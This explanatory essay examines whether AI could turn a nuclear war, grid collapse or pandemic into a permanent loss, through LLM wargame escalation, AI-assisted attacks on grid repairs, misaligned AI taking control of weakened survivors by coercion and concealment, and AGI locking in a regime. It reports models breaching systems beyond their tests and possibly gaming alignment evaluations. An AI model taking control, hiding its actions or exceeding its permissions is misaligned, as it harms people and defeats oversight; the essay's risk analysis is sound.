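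Jensen and colleagues object that earlier tests of models in nuclear scenarios, including Payne's, used invented countries. They also argue that a pattern in a model's answers counts as a real tendency only if it persists when the question is repeated or the options are reordered. Their own test uses 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

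In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8–23% of its answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model. Each escalation prompt was run five times, and on average a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when they advised North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models more likely to choose a nuclear option.

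These low rates don't contradict Payne's results as much as they seem to. His games contained about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the share of games in which someone used nuclear weapons would be:

*1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%*

A small risk in each decision can therefore add up to a large one over a long crisis. But 47% is only about half of Payne's figure, so the roles and the pressure to win probably contributed too.

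Jensen and colleagues accept that multiple-choice questions aren't realistic either, and neither study tested whether AI advice changes what human leaders do. The best comparison with people that they cite is a US-China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. It's reasonable to worry that AI advice could make a nuclear war more likely, but nobody can yet say by how much.

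The simulations also stop before any recovery begins. A nuclear war would destroy many data centres and chip factories, along with the trade that supplied them. This would remove much of the AI that might start a second round of fighting, as well as the AI that might help people rebuild. Commanders could still run smaller models on surviving computers, but with satellites and telephones broken, those models would have little current information. In Payne's games, the other side saw accidental attacks but couldn't tell that nobody had intended them, and survivors with poor communications would often be in the same position. If commanders relied on models that would never concede anything, they might also find it hard to end a war.

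Survivors could plausibly fight a second war over food, fuel or undamaged land, but it's much less clear that wars could keep preventing recovery forever. The destruction that stopped people rebuilding would also stop them replacing the missiles, aircraft and AI chips they had used up, so the next large war would be harder to fight. Regions that neither side had any reason to attack would meanwhile have time to recover. This makes endless fighting the weakest step in the argument that the damage would be permanent, unless the survivors regain their weapons each time they regain their industry.

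### A grid failure

Most power stations can't start without electricity, because they need it for their pumps, fans and control systems. They normally take it from the grid. If the whole grid is down, engineers have to do a black start, which means beginning with the few stations that can start alone. These are often hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel generators.

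Each of these stations first sends power along a line to a neighbouring station, which can then start too. The two stations form an island, a small working grid that isn't connected to any other. Operators gradually add more stations and customers, and join two islands once the islands' voltages match and their currents alternate in step.

They have to add customers slowly because a small grid is easy to upset. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. Before the stations have time to respond, it falls at a rate of:

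*f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)*

Here *f₀* is the normal frequency (50 hertz in Europe), *ΔP* the extra demand, *S* the capacity of the running generators, and *H* the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full power. On an island with 500 megawatts of generators and an *H* of 4 seconds, connecting a town that needs 25 megawatts would make the frequency start to fall by about 0.3 hertz per second. Without a correction, it would reach 47.5 hertz after about eight seconds, and at that frequency European power stations may disconnect to avoid damage. On a grid with 300,000 megawatts of generators, the same town would hardly change the frequency.

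Control room operators therefore have to tell a station to expect more demand just before a crew connects the next district. They also have to know which lines are damaged and which switches are open. If the telephones fail, crews may have to drive to each site and wait for instructions. Experience helps because demand is hard to predict when power returns. Fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all switch on at once, so a district can need much more power than it did before the blackout.

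Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. In the final report from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, 49 experts found that many factors had combined to cause the blackout, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain.

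By 15:30, Spain had eight black-start islands and had partly reconnected to the rest of Europe, according to Power Peak Digest. Some first attempts at a black start failed and some lines repeatedly disconnected, but Portugal's transmission system was fully working again after just under 12 hours, and Spain's after about 15 and a half. This is good evidence that engineers can restart a very large grid even when some of their plans fail. But the rest of the European grid had disconnected safely and still had power to share. If the whole continent had lost power, Spain would have had no working neighbour to reconnect to.

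| Step | What normally stops it | How AI could change this | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several continents lose power | Equipment that isolates a fault | Faster control, but also faster attacks | Observed in single regions, on several continents only argued |
| Operators can't restart the grid | Black-start stations, communications, trained staff | Better restart plans, but possible dependence on AI | Failed attempts observed, lasting failure only argued |
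| Attackers keep undoing the repairs | Good security, manual control, spare parts | Cheaper and more persistent attacks, but also better defence | Attacks on infrastructure observed, a lasting siege only argued |
| Nobody ever rebuilds the grid | Small local power systems, surviving engineers | Deskilling, but also AI that teaches | Only argued |

#### If restoration depends on AI

More automation might have helped during the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that grid problems became a complete blackout within 90 seconds, partly because of a lack of automation. AI could also speed up a black start by working out which lines to use when several are damaged.

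If operators relied on such a tool, though, it would have to keep working during the blackout. A tool running on a control-room computer with its own generator would be much safer than one in a distant data centre. But even a local tool would have been trained mostly on simulations, because real black starts of whole countries are rare. In Spain, operators had to adapt when stations failed to start and lines disconnected. If an AI system's plan failed in a way its training hadn't covered, the operators would need to understand the grid well enough to make another plan.

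Regular practice is the obvious safeguard. According to Digital Substation, the experts' final report calls for black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to voltage control or protection equipment. These tests would show whether operators had become dependent on AI only if operators sometimes ran them without it.

#### If attackers keep disrupting repairs

Attackers could also try to break into the control systems again during a black start. A simple model shows why their persistence would matter. Suppose restoration takes *T* hours without interruption, attacks succeed at random with an average gap of *g* hours, and each success sends the operators back to the beginning. The average time to finish is then:

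*g × (e^(T/g) − 1)*

For a restoration that takes 15 hours, about as long as Spain's:

| Average gap between successful attacks | Average time to restore the grid |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21 hours |
| 5 hours | 4 days |
| 2 hours | 5 months |

The last figure is probably far too pessimistic, because a successful attack would rarely undo everything. If it shut down one of eight islands, the other seven could keep running. Operators would also learn from each attack. But in the model, a delay can grow very quickly once attacks come faster than operators can finish a stage. Attacks that destroyed large transformers would be worse, since manufacturers build these to order and may take years to replace them.

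AI is making persistent attacks cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency described AI tools that search exhaustively, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run. In its November 2026 news release *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

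On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because of a Trump administration order. The attacks were not the work of a superintelligent AI. The notice describes breaking into computer systems and stealing data, which is far less serious than keeping a continent's grid down.

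The NCSC says the tools used in attacks so far exploit no new kinds of weakness and are easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. AI also helps defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the team behind Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month.

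But attackers may be improving faster. David Chismon, an NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

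Good security practice would be harder to keep up during a long blackout. Exhausted engineers might skip installing updates, replacing stolen passwords and watching for intruders so that they could get hospitals working again. They could instead disconnect the control systems from the internet and work the switches by hand. This would stop most remote attacks, but it would need equipment that still had manual controls and more trained people.

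The weakest part of this scenario is that the attacks would have to continue after the society they targeted had collapsed. Attackers need electricity, computers and a network that reaches their targets, and a blackout on several continents would take these away from many of them. An attacker in an unaffected country could continue, but that country could also send help. Survivors also don't need a continental grid to start rebuilding. The first public power stations in the 1880s supplied small areas, and a hacker couldn't attack a village's hydroelectric generator if it was controlled manually.

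### When smaller shocks add up

In each of these scenarios, one large disaster does most of the damage. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe through what she calls accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one of them triggers an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with decisive risk, which comes from an abrupt, very large event, such as a superintelligent AI pursuing a harmful goal.

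In her example, set in 2040, people can no longer tell real evidence from fake, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people don't believe official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without these earlier problems might have recovered quickly from the same attack.

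To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a society has 10 units of spare capacity, each shock uses up 3, and repairs restore 1 a year. If a shock comes every three years, the society fully recovers each time. If one comes every year, it runs out of capacity at the fifth. That shock is no larger than the first four, so someone who studied it alone would wrongly conclude that it was harmless. AI could do damage by making shocks more frequent or larger, or by slowing repairs.

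The three scenarios could combine. A pandemic during a blackout would leave fewer operators for the black start, and a war could destroy the spare transformers. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a loop in which broken communications delay repairs, which keeps communications broken for longer.

Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Both papers cite a 2010 study by Buldyrev and colleagues, which used mathematical models to show failures spreading between networks that depended on each other. But as Sienicki and Sienicki note, applying the study to real infrastructure requires evidence about actual connections and safeguards. No one has observed or simulated Kasirzadeh's whole sequence.

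She considers the objection that so many interacting harms are too complicated to predict. She replies that the complexity is real, and that recognising it would lead people to monitor how harms combine and look for early warning signs. That seems right, but she doesn't estimate where the critical thresholds are, so we can't yet use her hypothesis to judge whether society is close to one.

### Would the loss last?

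The main objection to these scenarios is that they explain how civilization might collapse but not why it wouldn't recover. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilizations collapsed without causing human extinction or a loss humanity never recovered from. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies worldwide.

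Her reply is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than past ones did, but a much weaker reason to expect it to last. COVID partly counts against her, since most economies were growing again within two years. As Rodriguez argues, the damage also has a limit, because survivors stop depending on each other once trade and communications have broken down.

Survivors would also be scattered across places with different climates, skills and dangers. A blackout would change little in a farming village that never had reliable electricity, and a war may never reach a remote island. RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction also treats this dispersal as a major obstacle to extinction. Scattered communities would struggle to rebuild industry on their own, but recovery could start in any one of them and spread.

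Time is on the survivors' side as well, unless something kills them first. Suppose that in each century they have a 10% chance of beginning a lasting recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying out. The chance that they recover before dying out is:

*10 / (10 + 0.1) ≈ 99%*

If dependence on AI halved their chance of recovery to 5% per century, they would wait about 2,000 years on average instead of 1,000. This would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but the chance of eventual recovery would still be about 98%.

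AI dependence matters more if the survivors live in a more dangerous world. If repeated wars or a damaged climate gave them a 1% chance per century of dying out, their chance of recovering first would be about 91% without AI dependence and 83% with it. That is a difference of eight percentage points, compared with one in the safer world. These numbers are invented, and survivors' chances would change over the centuries, but slower recovery seems most dangerous when another threat continues throughout the delay.

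Without such a threat, a permanent loss is likely only if the chance of recovery stays close to zero for thousands of years. Lost skills and broken equipment are unlikely to keep it that low, because people can relearn skills and salvage what they need. Exhausted fuels or ruined soils might, and so might an opponent that keeps working against recovery, such as AI systems that attack the survivors or a regime that nobody can overthrow.

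## Could AI systems destroy or displace the survivors?

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users didn't intend. Most writing about the danger is about whether such a system could overpower a healthy civilization of eight billion people. After a global catastrophe, it might face a few million hungry people whose governments, armies and communications had mostly stopped working. They might be too weak to resist it, or so desperate for help that they gave it authority they could never take back. Either way, a disaster they could have recovered from would become an existential catastrophe.

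### Defeat and delegation

AI systems might not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that systems with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber humans and control more resources. If a pandemic killed 99% of people but AI services kept running at full scale, the number of AI copies per living person would rise a hundredfold. A nuclear war would raise this ratio less, or even lower it, because it would also destroy many data centres.

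Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to monitor, restrain and stop them. They admit that nobody has a scale for measuring either. Still, the idea helps to show why the type of catastrophe matters. A pandemic would mostly weaken people, while a war would weaken the AI systems too. The worst case might be a failed takeover by misaligned AI, which the philosopher William MacAskill lists in *Better Futures* (2025) among the disasters that could kill billions without causing extinction. Survivors would know that the threat was real, but some of the systems responsible might still be running.

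Survivors could also lose control to AI systems much more quietly, by delegating decisions to them. In a region where a pandemic has killed most of the officials, for example, an AI system might take over the rationing of fuel, food and medicine for the winter. If it did this well, people might let it assign work and settle disputes too. Ten years later, some of them might want to turn it off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the right machines and can stop them without creating a worse hazard. In this region, turning the system off might mean that nobody got insulin the next month.

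Handing over authority isn't a permanent loss by itself, as Sienicki and Sienicki also stress. The region could keep its own ration lists, vote every year on whether to continue, and train people to take over. The loss becomes permanent only if every realistic way of taking authority back disappears and the AI keeps running for generations. Most of today's AI would stop long before then, because data centres need fuel, technicians and spare parts.

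### RAND's study of extinction

The most detailed attempt to work out whether AI could kill everyone comes from RAND, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, Alvin Moon and their colleague Lathrop published it in May 2025. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American, Vermeer explains that they tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

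| Case | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not, even if AI launched every warhead | Too many people in too many places |
| Pathogens | Plausible, but very hard | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering | Plausible, but very hard | Producing powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it |

In the third case, AI would have to heat the planet with greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, as far as the poles if necessary.

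For the second case, Vermeer calculates that a pathogen killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, the same number of initial survivors as in Rodriguez's Case 3. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Rodriguez is less optimistic about numbers that small. Both could be right, because people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth might still starve or freeze first.

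RAND considers it plausible that AI could help cause a pandemic deadlier than that. But many communities would cut themselves off once they realised what was happening, and AI would then have to reach them. Isolation protects people from an ordinary disease because nothing is deliberately trying to bring it to them. Whether it would protect them from AI depends on what AI could still do on a remote island after the ports and airports had closed.

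The results don't fully support RAND's hypothesis, since the team couldn't rule out two of the three cases. Vermeer concludes that it isn't absurd to think AI could cause extinction, though doing so would be immensely difficult and couldn't happen by accident. He opposes halting AI development, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research.

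#### The four requirements

The team also identified four things AI would need to cause extinction, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any one of them. RAND's scenarios start with AI attacking an intact world. If something else had already caused a catastrophe, some of the requirements would be easier to meet and others harder.

| AI would need | How an earlier catastrophe might change this |
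|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No obvious effect |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Fewer guards, but many of the systems no longer work |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | Easier, because people are desperate and few are watching |
| The ability to keep operating without human support | Harder, because many of the people who maintained it are dead |

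The last requirement matters most for survivors. AI would have to keep acting against the people who were left after society had started to collapse, when there might be nobody repairing its power lines. It would only need to outlast the survivors, but finding every mountain village in the world could easily take longer than a data centre would last without technicians.

### Would losing control be permanent?

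The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objecting that RAND gives no reason why a far more intelligent system would limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. Its main argument is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

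This is a good objection to treating RAND's requirements as a test that AI must pass all at once. An AI that ruled over people could make them build the robots and power stations it lacked, and so meet the fourth requirement decades later. It would also no longer need to hide. The weaker the survivors were, the less force it would need to take control.

But Rotterdam is a poor example of permanent control. Germany occupied the Netherlands with soldiers, and an AI would need robots or human followers instead. The occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. After a worldwide takeover, there might be no other countries left to help, but the AI's rule would still have to survive hardware failures, rebellions, rival systems and its own mistakes.

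A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. If an AI regime has a constant 1% chance of falling each year, the chance that it lasts *n* years is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. Having unlimited time helps the AI only if the yearly chance of losing power falls close to zero. Backup copies and machines that maintain themselves could plausibly achieve this, but the Observatory assumes permanence more than it argues for it. (The next section covers how human rulers might use AI for the same purpose.)

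One commenter on the reply objected that it offers no concrete plan that an AI could follow. Another thought it changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction and not loss of control. The second objection is fair to RAND, but permanent disempowerment is also an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes an AI that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves some humans as we conserve giant pandas. Such an AI would not meet RAND's first requirement, because it would not intend to kill everyone, but it would still end humanity's prospects.

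### When could AI do without people?

Both RAND's fourth requirement and the Observatory's unlimited time depend on AI self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems and machines to maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate about when this might happen between the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Cotra's test is whether the AI systems could keep going and increase their numbers if every human died of a plague one day.

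To pass, AI systems would have to run power stations, repair buildings and replace broken servers. They would also need to make new chips, which means mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and operating some of the most complicated factories in the world. Lee adds jobs that are easier to overlook, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling under floors to connect them. Machines could do 99% of the work at a Chilean mine and still need a person there for the last 1%.

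Robots can't do most of this yet. Companies make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, but Cotra accepts that they aren't very useful. They can dance, which mainly requires controlling large movements. Picking up an object without crushing it is much harder. Human hands can do it because they have many touch sensors and can adjust their grip precisely. Lee also doubts that the robots are durable enough. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

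| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | | Less than 10% |
| Median forecast | Within 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | | 10–20% |

They disagree partly about whether robots mostly lack good bodies or good brains. Cotra suspects they lack good brains. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly, and further growth would depend on how fast factories could build more. If factories made 10,000 capable robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. If output doubled every two years, it would take 17 or 18 years. Lee accepts that production trends are fairly predictable once they start, but doesn't think this one has started, because today's robots aren't yet good enough to count.

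He has also seen robots take longer to spread than expected. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well, and the company behind them has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere. Waymo's cars could handle 99% of situations long before they were capable enough to drive alone. He expects factories to keep buying cheap, specialised robots and hiring people to do whatever the robots can't.

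The other disagreement is about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. AI systems might have the same trouble. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, since they can't get enough chips. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. AI might also do without humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, as living cells do, though Lee thinks such technology could take decades to develop.

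Neither forecast is based on a count of the jobs involved. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and record which steps people still do. That map would be better evidence than either forecaster's intuition, and updating it every year would show whether the number of people involved was falling.

### Why the date matters

Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on the work of tens of millions of people. A catastrophe that killed most of them, or cut them off from their workplaces, would disable most AI. A misaligned system that planned ahead would have a reason to keep these workers alive, and perhaps to help prevent a pandemic. Once AI was self-sufficient, the same pandemic could kill the people who might resist the system without shutting it down.

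*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar view of what keeps people safe. It argues that catastrophe isn't inevitable even if an AI is misaligned and far stronger than humanity. The bleakest of the scenarios it considers is one in which the AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI that relied on human labour would have such a stake. Survivors might even gain bargaining power, as workers did after the Black Death, because so few people would be left to do work the AI needed, such as repairing power stations. But an AI that controlled the food supply might force them to work rather than bargain with them.

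The change would probably be gradual, because AI will need fewer people before it needs none. Cotra asks about a halfway point where people without specialist training wear cameras and earpieces, and AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse. The table shows what share of survivors such an AI would need.

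| People AI needs | If 99% die, leaving 80 million | If 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | More than a third of survivors | Not enough survivors |
| 1 million | 1 in 80 | Not enough survivors |
| 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 80 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 800 |

In the top row, AI would need the cooperation of a large part of society, at a time when most survivors would be busy finding food. In the bottom row, as Cotra points out, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee doubts that the number of people an AI needs could fall to thousands while it still needs any, because the jobs are spread over so many mines, cables and factories. The survivors would also have to be in the right places. But an AI whose only goal was to outlast the survivors could run a few data centres on existing chips, and would need far fewer people than one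 that aimed to grow.

How dangerous a future catastrophe would be therefore depends heavily on which forecast is right. Suppose a catastrophe is certain to happen in the next 50 years and is equally likely in each year. The chance that the catastrophe comes after self-sufficient AI is 80% if the AI arrives in 10 years and zero if it arrives in 50.

### How dangerous are current models?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They put less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their October review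 was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

The protection that comes from limited capability would mostly survive a collapse, because the remaining systems would probably not become more capable once people could no longer train new ones. Protection that relied on human monitoring would be much more fragile, because the monitors might be dead or looking for food. If models become capable enough that monitoring is the main thing keeping them safe, a catastrophe will be more dangerous than it is now. METR also judged the models against a functioning society, and a model too weak to threaten that society might still threaten one that had lost its police, its engineers and most of its computers.

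The protection may not last long in any case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

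There is also no reliable way to tell whether a model would try to take control. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled methods for measuring this, and that training may only teach models to do well on alignment tests. Real incidents are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, so the incidents show that AI can do unintended harm but are weak evidence that it would attack survivors on purpose. None of this research tested how models behave after a collapse.

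### AI as humanity's successor

If AI became self-sufficient and a pandemic then killed everyone, civilization might continue without humans. MacAskill mentions this possibility in *Better Futures* as one reason to give AI good values as well as making it obedient or keeping it under control. An obedient AI would have nobody left to obey, so its actions would depend on whatever values its developers had given it, perhaps without foreseeing this situation.

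MacAskill's examples of what AI might do with the resources it controlled range from making something worthless, such as paperclips, to simulating the torture of its enemies. It might also build a flourishing civilization, even if humans would find it strange. He acknowledges that good values are unlikely to help much after a hostile takeover, since developers who failed badly enough to let one happen probably failed to instil good values too. A natural pandemic, by contrast, would give no reason to think the AI was badly designed.

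In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill applies the same reasoning to AI takeovers. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization of its own. Someone who thinks this would be bad for the long-term future must therefore believe that the AI's civilization would be worse than ours, not just that some civilization is better than none. MacAskill suspects that most readers believe it would be worse.

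Human extinction would still be an existential catastrophe under the definition used here, however well the machines did afterwards. But someone who cares about what happens in the universe after we are gone has a reason to care about AI's values, even if AI did nothing to cause the disaster. MacAskill thinks AI companies are unlikely to plan for this. They want models that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy, whereas he would prefer a successor uncertain about morality and motivated to find out what is good.

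## Could AI make bad rule after a catastrophe permanent?

Survivors could rebuild their farms, power stations and factories and still lose most of what humanity might have achieved. For that to happen, the catastrophe would have to bring worse rulers to power or leave people with worse values, and those rulers would then have to use advanced AI to make the result permanent. Smaller catastrophes have brought worse rulers or values many times, but so far every tyranny has either ended or remained vulnerable to its ruler's death, defeat or revolt. Unlike the misaligned systems in the previous section, the AI here would do what its owners wanted.

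### Would survivors be less democratic?

Some researchers who care most about the very distant future think humanity would eventually get back on course after anything short of extinction. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015), an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy, disputes this.

Beckstead's main reason is that nobody knows what caused modern progress. Over the last few centuries democracy and religious tolerance spread, slavery became illegal and women gained rights, and he knows of no earlier period like it. Even the causes of industrialisation are disputed. The historian David Christian told him that some form of it was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next, while the economic historian Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture that developed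 in Europe. Beckstead guesses that there is even less agreement about social progress. He compares humanity after a catastrophe to a sapling that has lost 40% of its branches. An owner who doesn't know how saplings work couldn't be confident that it would still become a great redwood.

This is a good reason to doubt that progress would resume, but it isn't evidence that values would get worse. Beckstead also suggests some ways they might. A catastrophe could hit open societies hardest and leave authoritarian ones relatively stronger. A culture opposed to tolerance and equality could spread worldwide. An authoritarian regime could become established while science was stalled, and later use advanced technology to make its power permanent. He still guesses that a full recovery is significantly more likely than not.

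MacAskill is more definite. He thinks the world is more democratic today than it would probably be if history were rerun, so a catastrophe that destroyed existing democracies would probably leave a less democratic future. He also expects survivors to be less cooperative, trusting and impartial, and less open-minded about morality, though he offers no evidence for this.

The claim about democracies depends on which countries a catastrophe would hit. Some of the places most likely to keep growing food after a nuclear war are democracies, such as Australia and New Zealand. Russia and China would probably be among the targets, so democracies could make up a larger share of the surviving states than they do of states today. But the war would probably also hit the United States and much of Europe, and a democracy that survived might not stay one through years of hunger. There is no obvious reason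 to expect a pandemic to hit one kind of government harder than the other.

Democracy may also be less of a historical accident than MacAskill thinks. One rough count used an AI model to score 74 major civilizations on how democratic they were and how much they owed to earlier democracies. It found about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. If 40 societies developed separately after a collapse, and each had a 4 in 74 chance of inventing democracy, the chance that at least one would do so is:

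*1 − (70/74)⁴⁰ ≈ 89%*

This is weak evidence, since only the borderline cases got a quick check by hand and it's often unclear what counts as a democracy or as an independent origin. One democracy among 40 societies would also be a far smaller share than today's. But survivors wouldn't have to invent democracy, because they would remember it and have books about it. Industrialisation might also push societies towards democracy whatever their earlier history. Survivors would probably regain some democracy, but less than the world has now, if only because today's level is unusually high. It's much less clear whether their other values would be better or worse.

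Even if democracy and good values would eventually return, two dangers remain. A single totalitarian government could take over the whole world, leaving no free country to help its people or serve as an example. Or values could get worse for only a few decades, but people could build powerful AI in that time and give it those worse values.

### What happened after earlier disasters?

Past disasters have changed governments and values for better and for worse. During the Black Death, Christians in many towns massacred Jews, whom they accused of poisoning wells. Labour was scarce afterwards, and serfdom declined in much of western Europe. But landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened it over the following centuries. The effect of labour shortages seems to have depended on whether landlords were strong enough to stop workers leaving.

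The two world wars also had different results. The first replaced several empires with new democracies, but most of those in central and eastern Europe had become authoritarian by 1939. After the second, West Germany, Italy and Japan became stable democracies, while Soviet-backed governments took over much of eastern Europe. Much depended on who had won. American occupiers, for example, drafted most of Japan's new constitution. After a global collapse, there might be no democracy strong enough to help other countries set up democratic governments. Beckstead notes that the Second World War could also have ended less favourably.

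Famines don't reliably bring down the governments that cause them. Tens of millions of people died in China's famine of 1959–61, but the Communist Party stayed in power, as Stalin had after the Soviet famine of 1932–33. A famine can still do lasting damage to trust. Ireland's famine in the 1840s left deep resentment of British rule and strengthened support for independence.

Disasters can also make people more cooperative. The Second World War led governments to found the United Nations and adopt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* considers how catastrophes could help or harm cooperation over advanced AI. It suggests that promoting compromise directly, and building institutions that make it easier, would do more good than preventing catastrophes.

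We can learn little from these cases about a disaster that kills half of humanity. Beckstead points out that the 1918 flu pandemic and the world wars each seem to have killed less than about 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came before the rapid progress that a modern catastrophe might interrupt.

### How could AI keep a regime in power?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could preserve a set of values indefinitely. MacAskill restates their argument in an essay for Forethought. He imagines a government or alliance that dominates the world militarily and wants to enforce a constitution forever. It could do so in four steps, each removing a weakness of earlier regimes.

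| What the rulers do | Weakness it removes |
|---|---|
| Train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal | Rulers die, and their successors want other things |
| Let the AGI run the country, or make all military and police AI obey the constitution | Soldiers and officials can refuse orders or join a revolt |
| Store copies of the AGI in several places | A war or disaster can destroy a government |
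| Reload the original AGI to check that later versions still have its goals | Each generation interprets the law differently |

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, which no court has ever been able to do.

The copies matter because disasters have ended some bad regimes. Suppose a regime keeps copies at ten sites, and a later war has a 50% chance of destroying the copy at each site. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. As with Rodriguez's scattered groups of survivors, the chance would be higher if one event could destroy every copy, such as malicious software reaching all ten sites.

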